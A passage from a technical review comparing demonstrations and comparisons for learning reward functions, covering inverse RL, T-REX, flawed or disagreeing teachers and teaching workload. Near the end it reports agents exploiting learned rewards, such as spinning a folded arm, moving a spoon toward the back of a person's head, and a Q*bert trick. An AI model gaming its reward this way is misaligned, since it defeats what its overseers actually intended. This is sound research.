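*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses a more standard model of demonstrations. Its method is a form of Bayesian IRL, which keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and assumes that the expert is more likely to take actions with higher expected returns. The method learns the reward from the recordings without any practice, and a new policy then trains on that reward. The method can also learn from comparisons, and the team tested each kind of feedback alone before combining them.

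The experiments used three grid worlds and three control tasks. A score of 0 matches random behaviour, and 100 matches an agent trained on the true reward. In one test, the learners got far more comparisons than demonstrations. In the other, comparisons and demonstrations had the same budget of 64 items, or 256 in Lunar Lander, but demonstrations were capped at roughly 16 in the grid worlds and 32 in the control tasks.

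| Task | Comparisons and demonstrations in the unequal test | Score from comparisons | Score from demonstrations | Comparisons, equal budget | Demonstrations, equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 64 and 1 | 59.2 | 80.4 | 59.0 | 45.4 |
| Grid with a sparse reward | 64 and 1 | 80.0 | 95.0 | 70.0 | 60.7 |
| Grid with traps | 64 and 1 | 78.3 | 46.5 | 74.5 | 45.0 |
| Acrobot | 256 and 4 | 74.4 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 |
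| Cart-pole | 256 and 4 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 256 and 32 | 47.5 | 115.7 | 47.5 | 115.7 |

With the unequal amounts, demonstrations did better than comparisons on five of the six tasks, despite being far fewer. With equal budgets, comparisons had the higher average in all three grids. But the standard errors in the cliff and sparse-reward grids are about 10 points for each method, so those two leads could be due to chance.

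Some of the changes between the tests are hard to explain as effects of teaching. In Acrobot, where a two-part pendulum has to swing its tip above a line, the comparison learner scored 74.4 with 256 answers and 98.3 with 64. In the cliff grid, demonstrations did worse when the budget allowed more of them. Baur and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each test, and for Acrobot the equal-budget search also covered the settings of the policy's training algorithm. Tuning and luck may have mattered more here than the number of answers.

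High scores in cart-pole and Acrobot are also weak evidence about the learned reward. Episodes vary in length in the standard versions of both tasks, so termination bias alone can produce high scores. In Acrobot, a constant negative reward teaches the agent to finish quickly, which is all the task requires.

Middling scores in the grids have a similar problem. In a separate test, Baur and colleagues made the comparisons almost random, so that a gap of 1 in average reward per step raised the chance of the right answer only from 50% to 50.25%. Agents trained on these comparisons still averaged 46.9 in the cliff grid and 43.0 in the grid with traps. Perhaps they learned to stay out of danger without reaching the goal. Agents trained on demonstrations scored about 45 in the grid with traps, so the demonstrations may have taught them almost nothing useful there.

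Lunar Lander gave the clearest result. The agent trained on demonstrations scored 115.7, higher than the agent trained on the true reward, while the agent trained on comparisons scored 47.5. The standard errors are much too small to explain the gap between demonstrations and comparisons. The reward learned from demonstrations also remained useful for training new policies when Baur and colleagues increased the gravity and wind. A cloned policy deteriorated severely under the same changes.

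### Learning speed in steps and in items

The approaches need different numbers of environment steps mainly because demonstrations largely spare the agent the search for good behaviour. Branching makes this search extremely long. The search should be much shorter in a task such as walking, where even clumsy behaviour differs visibly in quality.

The newer studies mostly leave out the steps a comparison learner needs to produce behaviour worth judging. Metz and colleagues took their segments from agents that had trained on the true reward, for a million steps or more in the robot environments. In the control tasks, Baur and colleagues took their comparison clips from policies that already favoured good actions. Someone with a new task has no such agents, so the comparison learner would have to produce this behaviour through its own training. Studies with simulated demonstrations leave out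 the demonstrator's training, but a person who can already do the task doesn't need any.

One demonstration usually teaches an agent more than one comparison does. Baur and colleagues' unequal test and Larian and colleagues' grid-world measurements both fit this pattern. The advantage is smaller per minute of teaching. If we again assume a minute per demonstration and five seconds per comparison, the Lunar Lander demonstrations would take 32 minutes and the comparisons about 21, but the demonstrations produced a far better agent. In Acrobot and cart-pole, the demonstrations would take 4 minutes and the comparisons 21.

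Metz and colleagues found partly the opposite. When they reduced the number of items, every kind of feedback trained worse agents, but performance fell relatively little with comparisons, which suggests that the first few comparisons help more than later ones. Performance fell more with ratings and descriptions, although the test was somewhat unfair to them because their scales and groups still came from the full dataset. Metz and colleagues' demonstrations also lasted only 50 steps, whereas one of Baur and colleagues' could cover a whole episode.

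Amounts of feedback can be hard to match by counting items, even between two kinds of judgement. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) tests ratings against comparisons in six simulated robot tasks. It uses the same number of each, but notes that a comparison requires the teacher to assess two clips and a rating only one.

The largest amounts of feedback here are also far more than most people would provide. Metz and colleagues' 10,000 comparisons are about 14 times the 700 that Christiano and colleagues used for simulated robots. At five seconds per comparison, one person would need almost 14 hours without a break to provide them for a single environment.

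## Results with human teachers and the cost of their effort

Only a few studies have had people teach agents by both demonstration and feedback. In an early one, *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone (2011) asked 16 undergraduates who knew nothing about reinforcement learning to teach two small tasks both ways. They all started with cart-pole, then taught Mountain Car, in which the driver has to rock a car with a weak engine back and forth to get it up a hill. To demonstrate, the students steered with the keyboard. To give feedback, they trained a TAMER agent by pressing one key for praise and another for punishment. They practised each method before the recorded session, and after every teaching episode the researchers ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes to measure its performance.

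Demonstration produced better agents in both tasks, but its lead almost disappeared when students who gave feedback second were compared with students who demonstrated second. Those who gave feedback second had already steered the cart or car themselves, so they probably had a better idea of what good control looks like. Knox and colleagues recommend that people perform a new task, or watch someone do it well, before they train an agent on it by feedback. This qualifies the argument that judging takes less skill than performing, because a judge still needs to know what a good attempt looks like.

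Only two of the 16 students in cart-pole and four of the 13 who finished Mountain Car gave feedback second, so the order effect is based on very few people. A simulated coin toss decided the order. The imbalance probably also made feedback look worse overall, since most students gave it when they were newest to the task. Knox and colleagues ran no significance tests because the sample was so small.

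Instructions seemed to matter too. After 11 students had finished, the researchers told the remaining five to give feedback often, and the agents those five trained by feedback did better in both tasks. Their agents trained by demonstration also did better, although the new advice had nothing to do with demonstrating, so these five may have been better teachers. In an earlier TAMER experiment on Mountain Car, the trainers had more preparation and were told the high scores to beat. Their agents came much closer to the demonstrators' performance during teaching.

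Neither agent learned the kind of reward this comparison is about. The demonstration learner cloned the teacher's behaviour by copying the actions recorded in the most similar states, and TAMER scores single actions. One finding should still apply to other methods. Policies learned from feedback did at least as well as the behaviour the teacher had watched during training, while cloned policies did no better than the demonstrations and did consistently worse in Mountain Car. A demonstrator who never sees the agent act can't notice that it falls short of the demonstrations.

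### A humanoid robot and 31 teachers

In a larger study from Suay's (2016) doctoral dissertation, 31 people, including six who called themselves expert roboticists, taught a small humanoid robot to remove battery-powered toy bugs crawling on a table. The robot could pick up a bug with a magnet, sweep a bug towards the magnet, or wait. Each person used each of three teaching methods for ten minutes, in one of three orders.

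| Method | What the teacher does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive reinforcement learning | Rewards or punishes the last action, and can narrow the choice for the next one | At most about 22% of states correct |
| Behavior Networks | Moves the robot's arms through the task | Best at waiting, but nobody taught sweeping successfully |
| Confidence-Based Autonomy | Names the right action when the robot is unsure, and corrects wrong choices | Best at picking up and sweeping |

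A robot that never moves still gets 77% of states right, because waiting is correct in that share of the positions a bug can be in. Some robots taught by moving their arms reached exactly this score. Their teachers weren't impressed, because they judged the robot by how many bugs it removed. For this method, satisfaction was slightly lower when accuracy was higher.

The poor result for reward and punishment is partly due to the algorithm. It learned separately about each of 100 squares in the camera image and acted at random wherever it had no preferred action. Picking up a bug took about nine seconds and sweeping about five, so most squares were still untouched after ten minutes. A learner that generalized between neighbouring squares might have learned much more from the same button presses.

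Teaching went much better when the teacher understood the learner. The researchers could teach the task with all three methods within ten minutes. With Behavior Networks, an expert needed only two demonstrations, knowing that a bug had to be in the right place before each arm movement. Most participants let the bugs wander and accidentally taught the robot false connections, such as picking up after every sweep. In written comments, participants most often asked to know what the robot was sensing and had understood, and to be able to talk to it.

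Confidence-Based Autonomy is hard to classify as either demonstration or evaluation because the teacher demonstrates actions, but does so during training and often at the robot's request. Its success could come from the demonstrations or from this interaction. None of the three methods inferred a reward from demonstrations, so we can't tell from this study whether IRL would have done better than comparisons.

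### Telling the teacher what the robot is unsure about

Suay's participants wanted to know what the robot had not learned, and two studies from 2026 tested whether such information improves teaching. Suppose someone demonstrates how to carry a mug of coffee across a table, concentrating on keeping it upright and paying little attention to how close it passes to a laptop. The learner can't infer whether they don't care about the laptop or forgot about it.

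In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use the spread of the demonstrations to find features the teacher may have forgotten. A teacher who is controlling the mug's tilt will keep it nearly the same every time, but the distance to a forgotten laptop will vary widely. Their system names the features with a suspiciously wide spread and asks the teacher for new demonstrations that focus on them. It then fits one reward to all the demonstrations, relying on the new ones for the named features and on the old ones for the rest.

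Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm, which they guided by hand. Under each of three conditions, they demonstrated two tasks three times each. In one condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first performed the task as it currently understood it. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about, and the researchers made sure it always named the right one.

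On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward learned after an explanation scored 0.021 higher than before. After a plain request it scored 0.018 lower, and after the robot's own attempt 0.016 lower. These differences are small but statistically significant, and they depend on how the learner used the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues applied the same special weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without the weighting, the demonstrations given after an explanation lowered the score by 0.017, much like the others. So most of the gain came from knowing which part of each demonstration to trust. That knowledge depends on the explanation, because the learner can assume teachers focused on a particular part only if they were told to.

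Some participants also misread the request. When the robot was "uncertain" about the distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and others stayed as far away as they could. These demonstrations pulled the learned reward in opposite directions.

### Asking for comparisons instead

In October, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot starts from demonstrations that neglect a feature and takes these steps:

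1. It estimates a probability distribution over the reward weights from the demonstrations.
2. It keeps the estimate for features that the teacher showed well, discards it for neglected features, and pulls the weights of irrelevant ones towards zero. A language model judges which features are irrelevant.
3. It picks the pair of clips with the highest information gain, which now tends to be a pair that differs in a neglected feature.
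4. It tells the teacher which feature to look at, asks which clip is better, and updates the distribution.
5. It returns to step 3.

Step 2 matters because a standard learner takes the demonstrations at face value. If the mug often passed close to the laptop, the learner may initially treat this as acceptable and use its first questions to correct that error. With simulated teachers, the corrected starting point raised the score by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with the standard method.

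The researchers then had 12 people answer ten questions for each of two tasks, with and without the corrected starting point and with and without the explanation. Each change alone improved the learned reward significantly and by about the same amount, and the two together improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

The conditions favoured the method in some ways. A program produced the initial demonstrations, the system received the correct list of neglected features, and participants heard the four goals of the task in advance. The teacher also shouldn't concentrate on one feature for too long. In simulations with a single neglected feature, explanations helped for the first few questions, but then the score fell. Answers about the laptop alone don't reveal how to trade distance from it against keeping the mug upright. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority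 to give the named feature.

### How demanding the teaching feels

Both 2026 studies measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate six kinds of demand, including mental and physical, from 0 to 100. The October paper compares its participants, when they had an explanation, with participants in the earlier study who guided the arm after an explanation.

| Measure | Comparisons | Hand-guided demonstrations | p-value |
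|---|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 | 0.002 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 | 0.205 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 | 0.658 |

Only the difference in physical demand is clear. Physical demand is one of six equally weighted ratings and differs by almost 28 points, so it accounts for about two thirds of the gap in overall workload. With 12 people in each group, the study is too small to tell from the other results whether comparisons are mentally easier, harder or about the same.

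The two groups were different people in different studies, and they did different amounts of work before filling in the questionnaire. One group made 20 comparisons of simulated clips, while the other practiced and then gave six demonstrations on a real arm. Nobody knows how the ratings would compare after an equally useful amount of teaching.

Explanations affected workload about as much as the kind of teaching did. Average workload was about 25 for comparisons without an explanation and 24.2 for demonstrations with one. The May paper reports averages of 28.1 for demonstrations without an explanation and 25.6, rather than 24.2, for demonstrations with one. It found no significant difference between its three conditions.

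The teacher's effort also depends on the equipment. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people demonstrate three manipulation tasks by guiding the robot by hand, with a joystick and with hand gestures. Guiding by hand gave the shortest demonstrations and the lowest workload. A joystick would spare the teacher's arms, but these results suggest it could make demonstrating more work overall. A comparison of judging with joystick demonstrations might therefore have favoured judging more strongly.

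Some kinds of judgement are also more demanding to give than others. Koppol and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, divided teaching into four types and tested them with people in two tasks. Showing the robot what to do and labelling its behaviour as good or bad were the least mentally demanding and the most usable. *Evaluating*, in which people identify good behaviour, was the most demanding. *Sorting*, which includes comparisons, came in between. The common claim that feedback is easier to give than demonstrations may hold for a simple thumbs up or down, but not for every kind of judgement.

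### Cheaper forms of judgement

Scoring one whole attempt instead of comparing two saves the most time when attempts are long or a real robot has to perform them. If each attempt lasts 30 seconds, a teacher needs a minute to watch a new pair but only half that to watch one attempt. Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues tested scoring against comparisons in *Interactive Robot Task Learning*, using star ratings to teach a real robot a new movement. A five-level rating can carry up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information, against 1 bit for a comparison, so in theory scoring provides more information for less viewing time, but in practice ratings drift. Comparing each new attempt with the previous one also requires only one new attempt per answer, and it avoids most of the drift as long as the teacher remembers the previous attempt.

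Another option is *comparative language feedback*, in which the teacher says how the behaviour should change, as in "stay further from the laptop". Choosing one of two clips gives at most 1 bit, and the clips may differ in several features at once. If the reward depends on eight features, a teacher who names one feature and a direction selects one of 16 possibilities, which gives up to 4 bits and takes a few seconds. Language feedback also suits the participants in Suay's study who wanted to talk to the robot.

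Feedback in words has its own problems, because the program has to match the words to features it can measure, and "further" doesn't specify a distance. In the May study, a robot spoke and people interpreted what it said, and the misunderstanding over the laptop shows that even a short phrase about one feature can mean different things to different people. A robot is unlikely to find the same phrase easier to interpret.

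### Choosing a query by information and cost

If each kind of query has a known cost, a program can weigh the cost against what the answer is likely to reveal. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, built a learner that does this for demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and yes-or-no judgements. Before each query, it estimates the information gain of the best query of each kind, then picks the kind with the highest value of

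information gain / log(cost)

In three of the researchers' four simulated problems, the learner could ask for demonstrations. When all queries cost the same, it asked for one demonstration and then almost only for comparisons. When a demonstration cost 20, a correction 15, a comparison 10 and a yes-or-no judgement 5, it asked for a wider mix with more yes-or-no judgements. Averaged over the problems, it learned better than learners restricted to one kind of query, and better than a method that always begins with three demonstrations.

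The logarithm reduces the influence of effort on the learner's choice. A demonstration is counted as twice the effort of a comparison, but log 20 is only 1.3 times log 10, so the learner chooses the demonstration if it is expected to give just 30% more information. The formula works poorly with measured times. If a demonstration takes 90 seconds and a comparison takes 5, the demonstration needs to give only 2.8 times as much information, although it takes 18 times as long. If the same times are in minutes, the logarithm for the comparison is negative and the formula stops making sense. For measured times, it would be better to divide by the time itself.

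Fitzgerald and colleagues used example costs rather than measured ones, and their simulated teacher answered perfectly. They point out that mistakes have different consequences for different types of query. A mediocre demonstration can still complete the task, while a wrong yes-or-no answer gives the learner the opposite of the correct information.

In the simulated pizza-topping task in Callaghan's (2023) *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, each learner made 20 queries of a single kind to an error-free teacher. When the teacher and learner both used the simplest form of reward, the final score was 0.999 with demonstrations, 0.665 with comparisons, 0.432 with corrections and 0.186 with good-or-bad labels. By INQUIRE's weights, the 20 demonstrations would require twice as much effort as the 20 comparisons, and they would take most people several times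 as long. Callaghan also ran a study with 11 people, but it compared two forms of reward function, not ways of teaching.

### When a demonstration is worth the time

The best-known figures for judging time come from Christiano and colleagues, whose paid contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare two short clips. At that pace, the 700 comparisons for a simulated robot take 35 to 58 minutes, and the 5,500 for an Atari game take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. Christiano and colleagues report that their longest experiments took about five hours, so the contractors must have worked near the fast end of that range.

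Demonstrations have no typical duration. In the May study, people took about 15 to 17 seconds to guide the arm through one, not counting the time to reset it. Other tasks take minutes, and many attempts fail. The following calculation is purely illustrative. If a demonstration takes 90 seconds and a comparison takes 5, one demonstration costs as much as 90/5 = 18 comparisons. More generally,

comparisons per demonstration = (d/p + S/n) / (c + v)

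Here d is the time per attempt, p the share of attempts good enough to use, S the time needed to set up and learn the controls, n the number of demonstrations, c the time per comparison, and v the time spent waiting for each new pair of clips.

| Situation | Seconds per demonstration | Seconds per comparison | Comparisons per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 90 | 5 | 18 |
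| Half of all attempts fail | 180 | 5 | 36 |
| 30 minutes of setup, 20 demonstrations | 180 | 5 | 36 |
| 30 minutes of setup, 200 demonstrations | 99 | 5 | About 20 |
| Ten seconds' wait for each pair | 90 | 15 | 6 |
| Guiding an arm by hand for 17 seconds | 17 | 5 | About 3 |

The rate varies more than tenfold under fairly ordinary assumptions. Setup matters much less when a project needs hundreds of demonstrations. Judges may also need preparation, as Knox and colleagues found, and having to learn the task first reduces the saving.

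Demonstrations and comparisons can provide different amounts of information in the same time. In the earlier example of a route with ten independent turns, a perfect demonstration provides 10 bits and a comparison at most 1. Comparisons could therefore provide more information if a teacher can make 18 in the time one demonstration takes, but not if the teacher can make only three. The two methods break even when a demonstration takes 50 seconds. This assumes that every comparison provides a full bit, which is optimistic because many pairs have an obvious answer or don't differ in any way that matters. If the average comparison provides a quarter of a bit, the break-even point rises to 200 seconds, and demonstrating is the better use of time even under the starting assumptions.

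Waiting can greatly change the estimate of a teacher's effort when the agent has to train between batches of questions. Suppose the teacher answers in ten batches, with 15 minutes of training between them. The nine breaks add up to 135 minutes, during which the teacher could have recorded 90 demonstrations. The breaks only delay the project if the teacher can do something else, but if the teacher has to stay, perhaps to watch over a robot, they may take more of the teacher's time than answering all the questions.

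Teachers who work with a real robot do much of their waiting while it moves. Before the study with 31 participants, Suay taught the same model of robot to sort objects into two cups by giving rewards and hints about which action to try. The harder version of the task took 201 robot actions at nearly ten seconds each, or 31 minutes. Without the hints, it took 367 actions and 55 minutes. Pressing the buttons was a small part of the work, so reducing the number of movements saved the teacher far more time than a faster way to answer would have.

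## When teachers err or training is unstable

A method can be called reliable because it gives the same result from run to run, tolerates a flawed teacher, or learns a reward that still works in new conditions. These properties don't always go together. For example, GAIL can match an expert in every run but produce a classifier that can't train a new agent.

Runs can differ widely even with the same settings, as Freire and colleagues found for the comparison learner in *DERAIL*. More demonstrations may help. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *SD2AIL* that extra demonstrations typically make adversarial imitation better and more stable, and their method generates artificial demonstrations when real ones are scarce.

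Penson's *Analysis Of T-REX Inverse Reinforcement Learning When Provided Natural Data*, a small study by a high-school student, gives an example of unstable training. It used T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations, to train agents to cross an empty grid. With four demonstrations, seven of the ten runs scored about 0.94 and the other three failed, scoring below 0.15, so no run was close to the average of 0.69. With eight demonstrations, every run scored at least 0.93, but the difference in failures could easily be chance (p = 0.21). All ten runs also used the same demonstrations, which hides some of the variation.

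### When IRL reads a mistake as a goal

IRL assumes that demonstrators mostly do what they want. In the park example, suppose the teacher always wants to take the road but slips onto the grass in two of ten crossings. Because the slips are rare, maximum-entropy IRL still favours the road, with a weight of 1.39, and the agent does better than its teacher.

If the teacher steers so badly that six of the ten crossings end up on the grass, the weight becomes ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41. The program then treats a frequent mistake as a goal, and the agent crosses the grass every time, more often than the teacher did. GAIL would train the agent to match the teacher's 60% rate, because its classifier labels crossing the grass as typical expert behaviour.

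Two demonstrators with different aims can produce the same recordings as one clumsy demonstrator. If one person contributes eight road crossings and another contributes two grass crossings, the weight is again 1.39, and the program treats the second person's wishes as slips. Koev (2024), in *Conflict in the World of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on deliberately different rewards in Lunar Lander and a grid world, then mixed their demonstrations. IRL could still learn from the mixture, but the learned reward did not necessarily serve all the demonstrators. A program can fit a separate reward to each person only if someone has recorded who gave which demonstration.

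Some demonstrators are still learning the task, or still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who watches films of many genres before settling on thrillers. They prove that what a program can infer depends on how the person learns:

- Suppose we know only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice eventually vanishes. A program can then do almost as well as the person by assuming that their latest choice is the best one. But no program can guarantee to recover how good the other options are.
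- Suppose instead that the person always chooses better-looking options more often, and that their estimates of the options become accurate. The frequencies of their choices then reveal the rewards too, provided the program knows how consistently the person chooses.

Human demonstrations also have quirks that those of trained policies lack. Orsini and colleagues found that AIRL's reward formula worked best with machine-made demonstrations and GAIL's with human ones, and they suggest some reasons. People pause to think, so their recordings contain steps where nothing happens. They also decided when they had finished, whereas the agent had to act for exactly 200 steps, so it may have been unable to match them exactly. AIRL's formula sets no limit on the penalty for behaviour that the expert never shows, while GAIL's penalty is bounded, which may be better when an exact match is impossible.

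With human data, the classifier also did better when it was given only the states, not the actions. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is because the agent had to make the same movements at a different speed. In the nail-hammering task, some human recordings had such low returns that they were probably failed attempts.

### Ranking flawed demonstrations

An agent can surpass poor demonstrators if someone ranks their attempts. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which works as follows:

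1. Rank the demonstrations from worst to best.
2. Pick two of them at random and cut a clip from each.
3. Label the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times, and fit a reward to the labels with the Bradley–Terry model.
5. Freeze the reward and train a policy on it.

Suppose three attempts at cart-pole last 20, 50 and 90 steps. Standard IRL looks for a reward that rates all three highly, while T-REX looks for one that increases from the shortest attempt to the longest, such as a reward for keeping the pole steadier. An agent that maximizes the T-REX reward may balance the pole for much longer than 90 steps, but only if the features that separate poor attempts from mediocre ones also separate mediocre ones from good ones.

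Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents. They ranked the demonstrations by true return, then repeated the experiment with rankings from online workers.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, correct rankings | Accuracy of workers' rankings | T-REX, workers' rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
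| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

With correct rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, while GAIL beat the average demonstration in only one. But each T-REX score is the best of three runs, so the scores give little evidence of how reliably it performs from run to run.

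A high score also doesn't prove that the reward was good. The reward for Q*bert was a poor predictor of the returns of better play, and the agent got its high score by making an enemy jump off the edge, a repeatable trick that wasn't in the demonstrations. In Pong, the reward came to favour long games that neither side clearly won.

T-REX also beat the best attempts of human novices in three of five games, but failed in two maze games. In a simulated running task, it covered nearly four times the distance of the worst demonstrations (46.9 versus 12.5). With a simulated four-legged robot, it reached only 7.3, while the best demonstration reached 54.6.

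Sometimes no one has to rank the demonstrations. When Brown and colleagues sorted the robot demonstrations by when the learning agent had produced them, T-REX mostly did about as well as with correct rankings. Recordings of someone who is steadily improving may therefore be useful despite their early mistakes.

### When judges disagree

For the workers' rankings, Brown and colleagues collected six answers about each pair of attempts and kept the most common one, dropping ties and pairs where that was "Not Sure". If every worker had been right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would have been right in 91% of the pairs that weren't tied. The actual figures were between 59% and 88%, so the workers were often less accurate than 70%, or tended to make the same mistakes, which voting doesn't remove.

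T-REX did well in Beam Rider with 63% of the pairs ranked correctly and badly in Pong with 80%, so ranking accuracy alone didn't determine its performance. In a separate test on a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated about 15% of the pairs being ranked incorrectly.

Sometimes judges disagree because they want different things. Suppose 30 of 50 people want the robot in the park to take the road, and 20 prefer the shortcut over the grass. A majority vote records only that the road is better. Ji and Chen's Pref-GUIDE instead uses the share of votes, which gives the road a weight of ln(30/20) ≈ 0.41. One person who chose the road 60% of the time would produce the same weight. With either method, an agent that maximizes the reward always takes the road, so the 20 people who prefer the shortcut never get it.

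Asking each person some questions twice would help to distinguish careless judges, who contradict themselves, from judges who disagree with each other because their aims differ. When aims differ, someone still has to decide whose wishes should count.

### Judges who make mistakes

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built an early benchmark for flawed judges. It compares a perfect simulated teacher with five others:

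- One follows the Bradley–Terry model, so it often errs when two clips are close.
- One reverses 10% of its answers, including obvious ones.
- One skips pairs in which both clips are poor.
- One calls clips of similar quality a tie.
- One gives most weight to the end of each clip.

None of the benchmark's teachers gets tired, so it can't measure what happens when answers get worse during a long session. Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and a PPO version of Christiano and colleagues' method on four simulated robot tasks, with ten runs per condition.

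Both methods did fairly well when the answers were correct, but often did badly with the two teachers who gave wrong ones. Skips and ties were harmless, and with a four-legged walker they led to better agents than a perfect teacher who always picked a side, possibly because a tie shows that two clips are nearly equal and a forced choice loses that information. Treating every answer as only 95% certain, a common safeguard, hardly helped against wrong answers.

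Agents in Metz and colleagues' 2025 tests often tolerated noise better, perhaps because most of the errors were in comparing clips of similar quality. Real judges may be harder to learn from than any of these programs, since none of the methods in Zhou and Biyik's 2026 study predicted a real crowd's answers well.

### What people judge by

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people compare clips by total reward, but even a careful judge may not. Suppose an agent loses 1 point with every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the model predicts that people will choose each half the time, but most people would surely prefer the first.

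*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people judge by *regret*, which is how much a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. In an environment without randomness,

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)]

Here V is the best return still achievable from a state. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. If regret replaces summed reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted probability of preferring the first clip is 98%.

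The paper tested both models on 1,812 answers from 50 people, who compared clips of a delivery van in a grid after learning the reward or penalty for each event. Guessing would give an average loss of 0.69. The summed-reward model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, so the regret model predicted the answers better, but both left much unexplained. With about 180 answers or more, rewards fitted under either model always trained near-optimal policies. With fewer answers, rewards fitted under the regret model did so more often.

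Regret is harder to use because the program needs the best achievable return under every reward it considers. The paper approximated these returns in a small grid, but doing so would be much harder in larger tasks.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines the case where people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by summed reward. It then learns roughly the true reward plus a shaping term, V(s′) − V(s). Because V depends on the environment's dynamics, a reward learned from comparisons can fail when those dynamics change, which is the same weakness AIRL's shaping term is meant to remove.

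### When the model of the teacher is wrong

A learner also has to assume how reliable its teacher is. The choice model that covers both demonstrations and comparisons represents this reliability as a number, β, which many programs set to 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low.

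Suppose one clip is 2 points better than another under the true reward, but the teacher picks the worse one by mistake. A learner that assumes β = 0.5 gives this answer a 27% probability under the true reward. With β = 5, the probability is 0.005%, so the learner nearly rules out the true reward after one mistake. If β is too low and the teacher makes no mistakes, the learner is only less certain than it could be, and the true reward still fits the answers as well as any other.

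A reward network fitted only to comparisons can partly compensate for a wrong β by scaling its reward up or down. The choice of β matters more when the candidate rewards are fixed in advance, as in Ghosal and colleagues' grid worlds, or when a single reward has to fit both demonstrations and comparisons.

Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by giving the teacher a known reward to pursue and finding the value that best explained the resulting behaviour. They tried this with seven people, using slippery controls that made demonstrations harder to give. Using a separate β for each kind of feedback improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Separate values helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. The method requires people to adopt an artificial goal, and they may be more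 or less careful when they pursue their own.

β also affects which kind of feedback is more informative. In the simulations, demonstrations gave more information when the teacher was reliable, but comparisons gave more when the teacher was very unreliable, even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback. An unreliable demonstrator chooses almost at random among many paths, most of which reveal little about the reward. With comparisons, the learner can pick two clips that differ in the feature being investigated. Starting with demonstrations is therefore a poor choice when the teacher can barely perform the task.

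Estimating β helped when simulated teachers were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moment, but not when they were optimistic, acting as if good outcomes were more likely than they were. Merker and colleagues' 2026 method makes a more specific correction by relying on new demonstrations only for the features that the robot named.

Skalse and Abate studied how wrong the model of a demonstrator can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models are wrong in most applications, and looks for the exact errors each model can tolerate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines whether the inferred reward stays close to the true one, including when the model has the right form but the wrong parameters.

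The discount is one such parameter. Suppose a teacher with a discount of 0.9 takes 1 point now instead of 2 points in ten steps, because 2 × 0.9¹⁰ is only 0.70. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.99 would infer that the delayed prize is worth less than 1.11 points. If it could then take either prize immediately, it might choose the 1-point prize.

### How an agent exploits a learned reward

A reward that predicts a teacher's answers very well can still produce a bad agent. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted rewards to more than 52,000 simulated comparisons in each of three robot-arm tasks, then froze the rewards and trained policies on them.

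| Task | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the agent folded its arm and spun. The learned reward gave this behaviour a return of 45.0 and gave the policy trained on the true reward 3.4. Policy training had therefore worked, and the fault lay in the learned reward. In the feeding task, the spoon had approached the mouth from the front in most recorded attempts, so the learned reward favoured moving the spoon backwards instead of bringing it close to the mouth, and the agent moved it towards the back of the person's head.

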